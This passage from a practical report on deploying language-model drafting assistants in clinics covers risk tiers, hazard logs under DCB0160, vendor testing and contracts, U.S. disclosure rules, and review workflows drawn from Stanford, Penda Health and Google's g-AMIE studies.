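| Critical | Mainly autonomous or unsupervised use, or work on large patient datasets | Autonomous prescribing or diagnosis, mental health chatbots without clinician oversight | No routine use without extensive regulatory approval, safety trials, explicit consent, real-time human override and independent monitoring |

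The clinics' assistant spans three risk tiers. A reply about an appointment is low risk. A reply about a side effect or a result is harder to classify. A clinician confirms each draft, as in the moderate tier, but the patient then receives the text as advice about her care, which is close to the high-tier example. It is safer to apply the high-tier requirements to those messages.

Mohammad and colleagues base their risk tiers on clinical judgement and do not test them, and some of the boundaries are debatable. They rate a symptom checker that gives patients preliminary triage advice as only moderate risk and a tool that suggests opening questions for a remote consultation as high risk, even though a patient using the symptom checker may never speak to a clinician.

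A more basic objection is that a tool's tier changes with how staff use it. A nurse who types "is this rash serious?" into the drafting box has turned a writing aid into a diagnostic one, though the software hasn't changed. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* accepts this objection and assigns tiers by clinical context and consequences, so the same output may be acceptable in one setting but not in another.

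The tier can change even while the task stays the same. CHAI's risk tool rates a system as low, medium or high risk on a series of questions, eleven of them about life and patient safety in the version CHAI presented in July. The drafting assistant rates high for closeness to the patient, because clinicians use it as part of their judgement. It would probably also rate high for data transparency, since the developers of commercial models rarely let hospitals see their training data. It rates low for human involvement, because an expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it. If a busy clinic starts approving drafts unread, that rating becomes high. CHAI (2026) released a third version of the tool on September 2, but no version can detect this change from an intake questionnaire.

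Tiers are still useful, but because of this objection the clinics should assign them to uses. Each type of message in the intended-use statement can have its own tier, and a new type needs one before staff may use the assistant for it. The clinical owner then has to review what staff actually type and approve, since the original classification describes only what the committee expected.

### Hazard analysis under the English standards

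A tier determines how much scrutiny a use gets, but it does not identify what could go wrong. England has two standards for identifying hazards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. Both have legal force in publicly funded care under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The established editions date from 2018 and NHS England has had them under review, so an English deployer should check for replacements before starting. Clinics outside England can use the same method.

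The two standards follow nearly the same process because the manufacturer and the deployer see different dangers. The manufacturer knows how its software matches a message to a chart, but only the deployer knows that one clinic has a single nurse on Friday afternoons. The deployer builds on the manufacturer's hazard log and safety case report, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose.

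Under DCB0160, the deployer works through these steps:

1. Appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in clinical risk management, and write a plan that states which levels of risk are acceptable.
2. Define the scope, which for the clinics means the intended-use statement and the workflow around it.
3. Identify hazards by walking through the workflow with the people who do the work and asking at each point what could go wrong, both when the software fails and when it works as designed.
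4. Estimate the severity and likelihood of harm for each hazard, and compare the result with the plan.
5. Add safeguards, preferring changes to the design over warnings and training.
6. Estimate the remaining risk, and check that the safeguards work and have not created new hazards.
7. Write the deployer's own safety case report before launch, and keep the log up to date afterwards.

A list of known failure types helps people with the third step if they have never seen a language model fail. The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* identifies invented content, omissions, demographic bias, privacy weaknesses, limited explainability and automation bias.

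Language models fit awkwardly into this sequence. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine*, by Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, examines the European version, in which a manufacturer states a clear intended use and then defines, reduces and monitors the risks in order. It argues that, for medical language models, this "forward-walking" approach clashes with the EU Medical Device Regulation's requirement to state an intended use. A model that can respond to almost any text has no natural limit on its uses, so the deployer will discover some of them only by looking for hazards. The practical answer is to repeat the sequence, using the hazard log to revise the intended-use statement.

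### Scoring the risk

The usual NHS matrix combines severity and likelihood into a score from 1 to 5. *Risk management*, from New Zealand's health agency, Te Whatu Ora, describes a similar grid for the country's public-sector algorithms.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
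| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

"Considerable" includes a severe injury to one patient, and "major" includes one death or severe injuries to several patients. A score of 1 needs no further action, and a 2 is acceptable if reducing it further would be impractical or cost more than it is worth. A 3 is undesirable, and the deployer may accept it only if further reduction is impractical. The deployer cannot launch until it has reduced any scores of 4 or 5.

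Words like "low" are dangerous at high volume because even a rare fault can occur often. At 400 drafts a day and 240 working days a year, the invented group would produce 96,000 drafts annually, so a fault in one draft out of 10,000 would occur about ten times a year. The clinics therefore define likelihood by how often harm would reach a patient anywhere in the group: several times a year is high, about once a year is medium, once in several years is low, and less than once in ten years is very low.

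Testing cannot confirm the lowest frequencies on that scale. By the rule of three, showing that harmful drafts appear less than once a year would take 288,000 drafts with no harmful ones, which is three years' output. The estimates for rare harms are therefore judgements, and the log should include the reasons for them.

### Four entries for the drafted replies

All the entries below are invented.

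| Hazard and cause | Severity and likelihood at first | Safeguards | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency: a refill request mentions chest tightness in its last line, and the draft deals only with the refill | Major, medium: 3 | Software sends messages with listed symptom phrases to the duty nurse without a draft; the portal tells patients to phone in an emergency | Major, low: 3 | Lead nurse |
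| Wrong dose: the medication list is out of date, and the draft repeats an old dose | Major, medium: 3 | No drafts about insulin, opioids or blood thinners; software blocks any draft that contains a dose | Considerable, low: 2 | Lead pharmacist |
| Another patient's data: the software attaches the wrong chart | Major, low: 3 | Software compares patient identifiers and blocks a mismatch; the reviewer sees the name and birth date on the source record | Major, very low: 2 | Records-system manager |
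| False reassurance: the draft calls dizziness a common side effect because the software left out a note about a fall | Considerable, high: 3 | Software includes recent telephone notes and adds fixed warning-sign text; drafts may not call a symptom harmless | Considerable, low: 2 | Clinical owner |

Most safeguards make harm less likely but no less severe. The wrong-dose entry is an exception, because excluding the drugs for which a dosing mistake is most likely to be fatal also makes the worst plausible outcome less severe. The block on doses has to recognise "half a tablet" and "double it" as well as numbers followed by "mg", and the clinics should test it on all of these.

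The severity of a wrong chart is major because a software fault repeats, so one error in matching messages to charts could affect dozens of patients in a single morning. The automatic comparison comes first because even a careful reviewer may not notice the error if both patients are, for example, women in their sixties on blood-pressure tablets.

The false-reassurance entry changes the intended-use statement in two places. The assistant is now allowed to read recent telephone notes, which would include the dizzy patient's fall last week, and is no longer allowed to tell anyone that a symptom is harmless. Clinicians write the fixed text on when to seek help, and the software adds it to every reply about side effects, because instructions to be brief could lead the assistant to omit such advice. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language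 models*, a study of respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 gave the shortest and most readable answers, but it less often recognized all the warning signs and less often advised when to seek help. The study doesn't show that brevity caused the omissions.

The missed emergency still scores 3 after its safeguards. They lower its likelihood from medium to low, but the matrix gives both the same score at this severity. The phrase list will catch "chest pain" but may well miss "like a belt round my ribs". Under the rule for a score of 3, the clinics can accept this risk only if no further safeguard is practical. It would be practical for a nurse to read each new message before a draft appears. At 30 seconds a message, this would take 200 minutes a day across the group, or about 17 minutes per clinic. The committee should require this check. It could then enter a likelihood of very low and a remaining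 risk of 2, with a note that the estimate depends on nurses still reading every message when the queue is long.

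## Assessing the vendor and the contract

Several safeguards in the clinics' hazard log are features of software the clinics don't own. Only the vendor can make the product block a dose, compare patient identifiers or read recent telephone notes. The group has to find out whether the product does these things, test that they work, and write the features the clinics rely on into the contract. It should do this before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

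### The evidence request

The clinics start with five written questions. The vendor and its answers here are invented.

| Question | Vendor's answer | What the clinics still need |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version did you test? | "A leading frontier model" | Name, version, date, settings and instructions |
| On whose patients? | 2,000 messages at one teaching hospital | The share from primary care, and results by age and language |
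| Who ran the test? | The vendor's clinical team | The test plan and graded drafts, or a repeat by outsiders |
| Compared with what? | Clinicians preferred a draft to no draft | A comparison with replies that clinicians wrote themselves |
| What failed? | "No critical errors" | The definition of "critical", and every harmful draft |

The question about failures is probably the most useful. A drafting tool run on 2,000 messages will produce some bad drafts, so a vendor with none to show either didn't look hard or won't share what it found. The vendor's comparison is also weak, because a busy clinician may prefer a draft to an empty reply box even when the draft is worse than what they would have written.

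Vendors can also quote the model developer's scores as if they described the product. A HealthBench score usually measures the base model without the vendor's instructions, selection of chart data or output filters. In a test of the product, the software picks the relevant facts out of the chart. If testers pasted those facts into the prompt by hand, they tested the model rather than the product.

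Good results on one task may not carry over to another, even within one organisation. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine built its own platform for using language models with patient records. In early pilots, two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were. The pilots were small (the first covered 29 patients), but the gap is wide enough that the clinics shouldn't accept a vendor's results for visit notes as evidence about portal replies.

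### The local acceptance test

The clinics can run their own test on 300 of last year's messages, as well as the replies that staff actually sent:

1. Draw the 300 at random from the message types that the intended-use statement includes. Add about 60 hard cases and score them separately, such as a refill request that ends with chest tightness, a message with a hidden instruction, and a message about a child, for which the software should produce no draft.
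2. Remove identifying details from the messages and the charts. Shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so that a fall last week still comes before today's message. Free text is hard to clean completely, so someone should check it before it leaves the clinics.
3. Fix the product's version and settings, and save the full request that the software sends to the model for each draft.
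4. Have two clinicians grade every draft and every real reply for harm, without telling them which is which.
5. Write down the pass rule before anyone sees a result.

At an invented two minutes per text, grading 600 texts twice takes 40 hours.

The pass rule should take into account how high the true rate of harmful drafts could be. If none of the 300 random drafts is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%. With one harmful draft, the bound is about 4.7/300, or 1.6%, and with two it is about 6.3/300, or 2.1%. At 400 drafts a day, a tool that produced two harmful drafts in the test could therefore produce about eight a day in use, before review.

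A rule that allows no harmful drafts often rejects good products. If the true rate is one harmful draft in 1,000, the chance of finding none in 300 drafts is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, so this fairly good product would fail about a quarter of the time. A product with one harmful draft in 100 would pass 5% of the time.

The clinics can do better by deciding in advance that if the first sample contains exactly one harmful draft, they will grade a second random sample of 300, which must contain none. No other result requires extra grading. Under this rule, the better product passes 91% of the time, while the worse one still passes only about 6%.

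The clinics can use the saved requests to find the cause of a failure. If a draft doesn't account for the dizzy patient's fall, they can check whether the request included the telephone note. If the note was missing, the vendor has to change what the software selects, and a stronger model wouldn't help. If the note was there, the model or its instructions failed.

The clinics should keep the test cases and grading criteria out of the vendor's development work. Otherwise the vendor could tune the product to those 300 messages, and the clinics couldn't use them again after an update.

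### Model cards and the federal disclosure rule

A model card is a short standard document about what a model is for, how its developer built it and how well it performs. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), a study of AI model cards in general, found that almost all stated intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. None discussed trade-offs, such as the one between accuracy and fairness.

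Templates made for healthcare require more information. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025) has fields for the site, version, last update, target population, and the place and period of the training data. The CHAI (2024) card describes the whole solution in a particular health use, so it suits a drafting tool better than a card for the base model. With both templates, the vendor supplies the information, so the clinics should check it.

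American buyers have also had a legal right to some of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal programme that certifies health-record software. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools. These are standard facts about how the developer built, validated and maintained a tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified software, and the California Attorney General (2026) likened the attributes to a nutrition label.

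The label could lack some of the facts a buyer most needs. Under the rule text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), a developer could leave blank attributes such as testing on outside data, evidence about outcomes, performance on local data and the schedule for updates, but the software had to indicate that the information was not available. The duty also covered only tools that the record developer supplied as part of its certified software, and it was arguable whether a tool that drafts messages counted as decision support.

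ONC has withdrawn the requirement. It proposed the change in December 2025 as part of its HTI-5 rule and published the final version on October 28, 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the final rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but still ends the source-attribute duties and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Both changes take effect on December 28, 2026.

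ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. At the proposal stage, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. However, low use by clinicians is a weak argument against disclosure to buyers. A nurse with a full inbox has little reason to open a list of 31 attributes, but a purchasing committee that reads it once could reject a tool because of it. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that the change shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that would restore any disclosure duty.

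Until then, buyers have to get the information through their contracts. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their licence and service agreements for this reason. The twelve clinics can attach the old list of 31 attributes to their evidence request and ask the vendor to answer each one or explain why it can't. They can also ask for a description of how the vendor manages risk. Epic published one for its predictive tools, *Predictive DSI*, in March 2025, so the request is not unusual.

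### Usage terms that require professional review

The clinics will sign with the product vendor, but they may also have to follow the model developer's rules if the vendor passes those rules on to its customers. Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, treats patient care and medical guidance as high-risk uses. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the output before it goes out, and the organisation must disclose its use of AI and is responsible for the output's accuracy. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Both companies revise their policies, so the clinics should read the versions in force when they sign.

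Professional review is a sensible safeguard that the clinics had already planned, but a term that requires it also moves responsibility to the deployer. If a nurse approves a draft that wrongly reassures the dizzy patient, the developer can reply that a professional checked it. If she approved it without reading it, the clinics have broken the terms, and the vendor may argue that its own promises no longer apply. Neither company has to give the nurse enough time to check drafts, or show her the telephone note that the software left out.

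The clinics should therefore ask the vendor for something in return, such as showing reviewers which parts of the chart the model received and confirming in writing that a registered nurse counts as a qualified reviewer for replies about side effects. Any estimate of time saved should also subtract review time. If each review took one minute, an invented figure, reviewing 400 drafts a day would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of staff time.

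### Contract terms that affect safety

The periods in this table are invented, but the clinics need a definite number for each.

| Term | What to ask for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or chart selection; a test copy; a right to delay | The clinics passed one product in their test and are now using another without knowing it |
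| Logs | The request, draft, version and final reply for every message, kept for two years | After a harmful reply, nobody can tell whether the software omitted a note or the model ignored it |
| Faults at other customers | Notice within two working days of any fault that could harm patients | The vendor learns in March that its software mixes up charts, and the clinics learn in June from a patient |
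| Training on patient data | None without separate written agreement, and fixed deletion dates | Patients' messages shape a model from which the clinics can't remove them |
| Subcontractors | A list of names, the same duties for each, and notice before a replacement | The vendor moves to a cheaper host, and patient data goes to a company that nobody has assessed |
| Security | Yearly independent testing that includes prompt injection, and prompt notice of a breach | One stolen vendor password exposes charts from all twelve clinics |
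| Indemnity | The vendor pays for losses its faults cause, up to a cap based on a plausible loss | The clinics pay for a fault they could neither see nor repair |
| Exit | A right to leave if an update fails the local test, with the logs exported and patient data deleted | The clinics keep paying for a tool they have switched off, or lose the records they need to answer a complaint |

Busch, the radiology researcher who warned about silent retrieval failures, also told Arnett that health systems should ask vendors whether they can lock the model version, test an update, or roll it back. The clinics probably can't get a permanent right to refuse updates, because developers eventually retire old models and the vendor can't keep one running alone. A 60-day delay would still give the clinics time to repeat their test. If the new version failed, they could switch the tool off, and the contract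 should let them stop paying when they do.

A small group of clinics may have to choose which terms to negotiate for. It should put logs, fault reports and notice of changes ahead of a generous indemnity, because it can buy insurance but can get this information only from the vendor. It should also strike out any confidentiality clause that would stop it from describing a fault to other customers or to a safety body. Such a clause could forbid the anonymous sharing that the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends.

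Counsel will need to check the privacy law behind the data terms and whether a court would enforce the indemnity.

### Building instead of buying

An organisation that runs its own platform can decide when to change models and what to log. Stanford's account of its system, ChatEHR, describes in unusual detail what this involves, but the people who built the system also wrote the account and estimated ChatEHR's value.

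Stanford began in January 2024 with a secure web page where staff could use language models with patient data. Staff had to copy and paste text from the chart, which limited use. Commercial tools inside the health record avoided the copying, but Shah and colleagues found them too divided by task and role. A pathologist, for example, couldn't use the record vendor's summary tool before reading a slide. Shah's team also wanted to depend less on outside vendors.

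ChatEHR collects a patient's record, including data from other hospitals, and sends it to one of several models. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it and processes the parts separately. Staff can use an "automation", which runs fixed instructions on fixed types of data, for example to find patients who might qualify for hospice care. Clinicians can also ask anything about one patient in a chat window inside the record.

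Automations and chat windows need different evaluations. For each automation, the team builds a test set with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and reruns it whenever a developer updates or retires the model. Nobody can write such a set for a chat window, because users decide what to ask, so the team sorts the logged questions by task and checks the common tasks for errors. Only ten of the twenty most common tasks matched a task in MedHELM, the medical benchmark suite the team had used to help choose its models.

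Summaries were the most frequent request. In a sample of 719 from autumn 2025, the average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradicted the record). Half of the summaries had at most one such error. Typical mistakes in the pilot involved the order of events, laboratory values and who had done what.

These figures are estimates, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the checking. It received only the passages that a search had retrieved from the record, so it could have marked a true statement as unsupported if the search missed the right note. It also checked only what each summary contained, not whether important facts were missing. User ratings don't make up for these limits, since only about 5% of users gave any. Even so, a buyer should ask a vendor for the same kind of error rate, measured on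 real records.

Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025, after its executives reviewed the pilot results. Within about three months, 1,075 people had completed the training and around 100 were using it daily. Their queries cost 16 cents each, or about $1,500 a month in total.

The estimated benefit is much less certain. Shah and colleagues value the chat window at $2.2 million a year, assuming that each of 300 daily queries saves ten minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour. That total requires the same use every day of the year. If a query saved two minutes, the benefit would be about $440,000. The researchers note that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work. They estimate $6 million in overall first-year savings, excluding the value of better care, but give no figure for the cost of staff, although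 the work took about a year and a half and drew on the whole IT department.

Staff costs would be the deciding factor for the twelve clinics. At Stanford's 16 cents per query, 96,000 drafts a year would cost about $15,400 in model fees. One engineer at a hypothetical $180,000 a year would cost nearly twelve times as much, and couldn't run a clinical system alone. The clinics would still depend on a model developer unless they ran an open model on their own computers, which would require more staff.

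Some larger organisations are also moving towards vendors. Stanford Medicine Children's Health and Boston Children's Hospital both built internal chatbots and are now starting to adopt OpenAI for Healthcare. Lindenauer of Boston Children's told Arnett that a partnership will probably make more sense in the long term, given the resources needed and the pace of innovation. The hospital is keeping its own tool while it evaluates the new one. The twelve clinics should buy a vendor's product and, like Stanford, own the test set and rerun it whenever the model changes.

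## Designing the workflow and placing the human review

A product can pass the clinics' acceptance test and still fail in use, because the test doesn't cover when the draft appears, what the reviewer can see beside it, or how long she has to read it. The clinics have to decide these things themselves or accept the vendor's defaults.

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, has documented in unusual detail how it built its assistant, AI Consult, and what happened when 15 clinics used it (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). AI Consult checks the record while the clinician is writing it and warns of possible mistakes. Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship year and then treat patients of all ages.

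### What starts the assistant, and who goes first

Penda's first version, in February 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician leaves one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

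In testing, closing a warning counted as leaving a field, which triggered a check of the half-written note and produced another warning. After launch, many simultaneous requests slowed the software, and Penda had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

Most drafting tools prepare a reply as soon as a message arrives, so the draft is ready when the nurse opens the message. Under the clinics' hazard log, a nurse must already read each message before a draft appears. The simplest way to enforce this is to have the tool draft a reply only when the nurse requests one. After reading the message, she can request a draft, phone the patient or pass the message to a doctor.

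She could also briefly note what the reply must cover before reading the draft. For the dizzy patient, the nurse might type "falls? don't stop suddenly" and then compare the draft with her note. Penda's tool follows a similar order, with the clinician entering a diagnosis before the software comments on it. Korom and colleagues did not compare this order with the reverse, so their study can't show how much committing first helps. The experiments on missed errors in the next section address that question more directly.

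Visit notes written from recordings are a simpler case of drafting and signing. The clinician was in the room and can check the note against her own memory if she does so soon after the visit. The note should stay visibly unsigned until she has checked it, so that colleagues don't rely on it. Her signature also supports the bill. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that insurers and regulators worry note-writing software may inflate billing by documenting more diagnoses and more complex care. A good signing screen would therefore list each diagnosis the software added, with the part of the conversation it came from.

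### Where the output appears and whether it interrupts

AI Consult gives each response a colour. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. She can still leave her plan unchanged after acknowledging it.

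The earliest design had only red warnings. Clinicians missed useful advice about less serious problems, and when no warning appeared, they waited in case one was still coming. The green tick removed the need to wait.

Penda set the thresholds mainly by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs stayed red because a clinician can't choose tests safely without them. Missing history details had also triggered red warnings, but Penda relaxed that rule because following it would have required staff to change their note-taking too much. Penda later stopped the tool from asking for tests its clinics didn't offer, in response to clinicians' feedback.

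The twelve clinics need far fewer interruptions than this because a nurse reviewing a draft is already looking at the assistant's work. The draft should appear in the ordinary reply box with a clear label. Only two events from the hazard log justify a window that stops her from continuing: a mismatch between patient and chart, and a dose in the draft.

### What the reviewer sees, and what happens if nobody acts

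A nurse reviewing a portal draft usually hasn't just spoken to the patient, so the screen has to show her the evidence. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked ten outpatient doctors what they would need to oversee an AI's consultations. The resulting screen shows the full conversation beside the AI's note, and the doctor can edit every part of the note. The clinics should likewise show the patient's message, the draft, and the dated chart entries the model received. A telephone note about a fall, for example, should be visible without a click. If the software left that note out, the nurse should be able to see that the model received no telephone notes.

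When a Penda clinician ignores a warning, the clinician's own plan goes ahead. If nobody acts on a portal draft, the software must not send it. That rule protects the patient from a bad draft but can leave them without a reply, so the clinics also need a time limit. In a hypothetical version, a message still unanswered after four working hours moves to a duty nurse for the whole group, who has to clear the list before the clinics close on Friday.

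### What Penda measured

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, half the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, could see AI Consult's responses. For the others, Penda used silent running, in which the software checks live cases and records its output without showing it. In total, 57 clinicians could see the responses and 49 could not. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

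During a settling-in period in February, clinicians received training but little further encouragement to use the tool. Those who could see the red warnings left them unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as those who couldn't see them. Penda reviewed the warnings, judged most of them sound, and began encouraging clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and presented real cases in which a warning had improved care. Managers tracked the share of each clinician's visits that ended with an unresolved red warning, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. That share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the group without it.

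To measure quality, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. These results cover the main period, from March 1.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
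| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

The relative figures don't show how common errors were. Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, the rate fell from about 35% to about 29%. The same calculation for treatment errors gives a fall from about 57% to 49%. Even with the tool, about half of visits contained a treatment error by the raters' standard.

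The raters judged only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. This explanation fits history-taking best and prescribing less well, because the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions in the group with the tool, and a fuller note can justify a drug but can't change which drug the patient received. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

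The study found no clear benefit that patients noticed. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain this difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. For a clinician who sees 30 patients a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about an hour and 40 minutes to the day.

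OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the records. Several of its employees are co-authors, and the tool ran on its GPT-4o model. Other co-authors work for Penda, which designed the tool. The random assignment and blinded rating limit how much these interests could have affected the results, but independent confirmation would still be valuable. This report discusses a later randomised trial of the tool under the staged introduction of an assistant.

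Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and the software had produced red warnings in both cases. In one case, the software was running silently, so the clinician could not see the warnings. The other death came early in the settling-in period, when red warnings did not appear reliably and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

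The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% during the settling-in period and 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the work on uptake. They had also fixed the slow responses and revised the instructions by then, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of a better tool.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also risks rewarding them for clearing warnings even when the warnings are wrong. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis. In the other 54%, the clinician may have been right to ignore the warning. Physicians also found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with green for treatment. For tests, the colour was unrelated to the error rate. A deployer that copies Penda's measure should have someone read a sample of the ignored warnings before coaching anyone.

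### How many alerts are false

Suppose the clinics add a second model that checks each draft and flags those that may be harmful. Its usefulness depends on how common harmful drafts are, as well as on how good the checker is. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful drafts that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound drafts that it leaves alone. For 400 drafts:

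True alerts = 400 × *p* × sensitivity

False alerts = 400 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

If 2% of 400 drafts were harmful and the checker had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (all invented rates), it would catch 7.2 of the 8 harmful drafts on average. It would also wrongly flag 39.2 of the 392 sound ones.

| Case (invented) | Harmful drafts | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
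|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 8 (2%) | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 39.2 | 84% |
| Higher threshold | 8 (2%) | 75% | 98% | 6.0 | 7.8 | 57% |
| Errors as common as at Penda | 140 (35%) | 90% | 90% | 126 | 26 | 17% |

At the first setting, five in six alerts would be wrong, and a nurse would probably start closing them unread. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alerts, but the checker then misses an average of 2.0 harmful drafts a day, up from 0.8. The clinics have to decide whether catching 1.2 more harmful drafts a day is worth 31 more false alerts.

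The last row uses the diagnostic error rate implied for Penda's clinicians without the tool. When a third of cases contain an error, most alerts from even a moderately accurate checker are correct. The same software would produce a larger share of false alerts in a health system with fewer errors, so Penda's experience with red warnings may not apply there.

Repeated checks make a false warning more likely during a visit. Penda's clinicians received about 7.6 responses per visit. If each check had a 2% chance of a false red warning, and the checks were independent, about 14% of visits would have at least one. Checks on the same patient probably aren't independent, so the true share could be lower, with the false warnings concentrated in fewer visits.

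### Where to place the review

Alerts direct a clinician's attention to particular cases, but the deployer still has to decide when a person checks the work. The twelve clinics plan prior review, in which someone reviews the assistant's output before it is used. In a variant called delayed sign-off, an assistant that talks to patients gathers information by itself, and a clinician approves any diagnosis or advice before the patient receives it.

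| Form | What it can prevent | Staff time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Any error the reviewer notices, before it reaches the patient | Every output | Approval without reading when the queue is long |
| Live supervision | The rest of a conversation that is going wrong, though the first harmful sentence may get through | A clinician available throughout every conversation | Attention drifts when nothing has gone wrong for hours |
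| Delayed sign-off | A wrong diagnosis or plan, but not a harmful remark during the questioning | One review per patient, at a convenient time | The reviewer relies on the summary and doesn't open the conversation |
| Retrospective audit | Repetition of an error, but not its first occurrence | A sample only | The sample is too small or comes too late |

Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth company Alan that operates with something close to live supervision. A general practitioner is assigned to every conversation, must rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit the reply or take over. That is quick for a doctor with other work, but a patient could act on a bad reply in that time. The service can also handle only as many conversations as its doctors can follow. The Boston study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, used live supervision.

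Audit takes much less staff time. Checking 20 of the clinics' 400 daily replies at two minutes each would take 40 minutes. But each harmful reply would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the patient would already have read it. Audit therefore suits errors that staff can correct afterwards, such as a wrong clinic address. Relying on audit for replies about side effects would also conflict with the model developers' terms on professional review.

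### Delayed sign-off in Google's g-AMIE study

Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that can question patients but may not give them individual advice. The ban covers any diagnosis and any test, treatment or lifestyle change meant for that particular patient. The system consists of several agents, which here means copies of a language model with separate instructions and jobs:

1. A dialogue agent takes the history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. It then summarises the conversation and asks the patient to correct it.
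2. A guardrail agent checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the reply up to three times.
3. A third agent writes a structured note for the doctor and a draft message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads both on the review screen, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The workflow includes a guardrail agent because instructions alone are a weak safeguard. A worried patient will press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may offer one.

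The researchers tested the system in 60 simulated scenarios, conducted by text with actors as patients. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same task under the same ban. More experienced doctors reviewed all the cases without knowing who had questioned the patient, and independent physicians rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
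|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice while questioning | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

In one consultation in ten, a rater thought g-AMIE had given some individual advice, though never definitely. The reviewing doctor would see any such advice only afterwards. It is also not always clear what counts as individual advice. When three raters judged earlier AI conversations turn by turn, they agreed on 80% of the turns.

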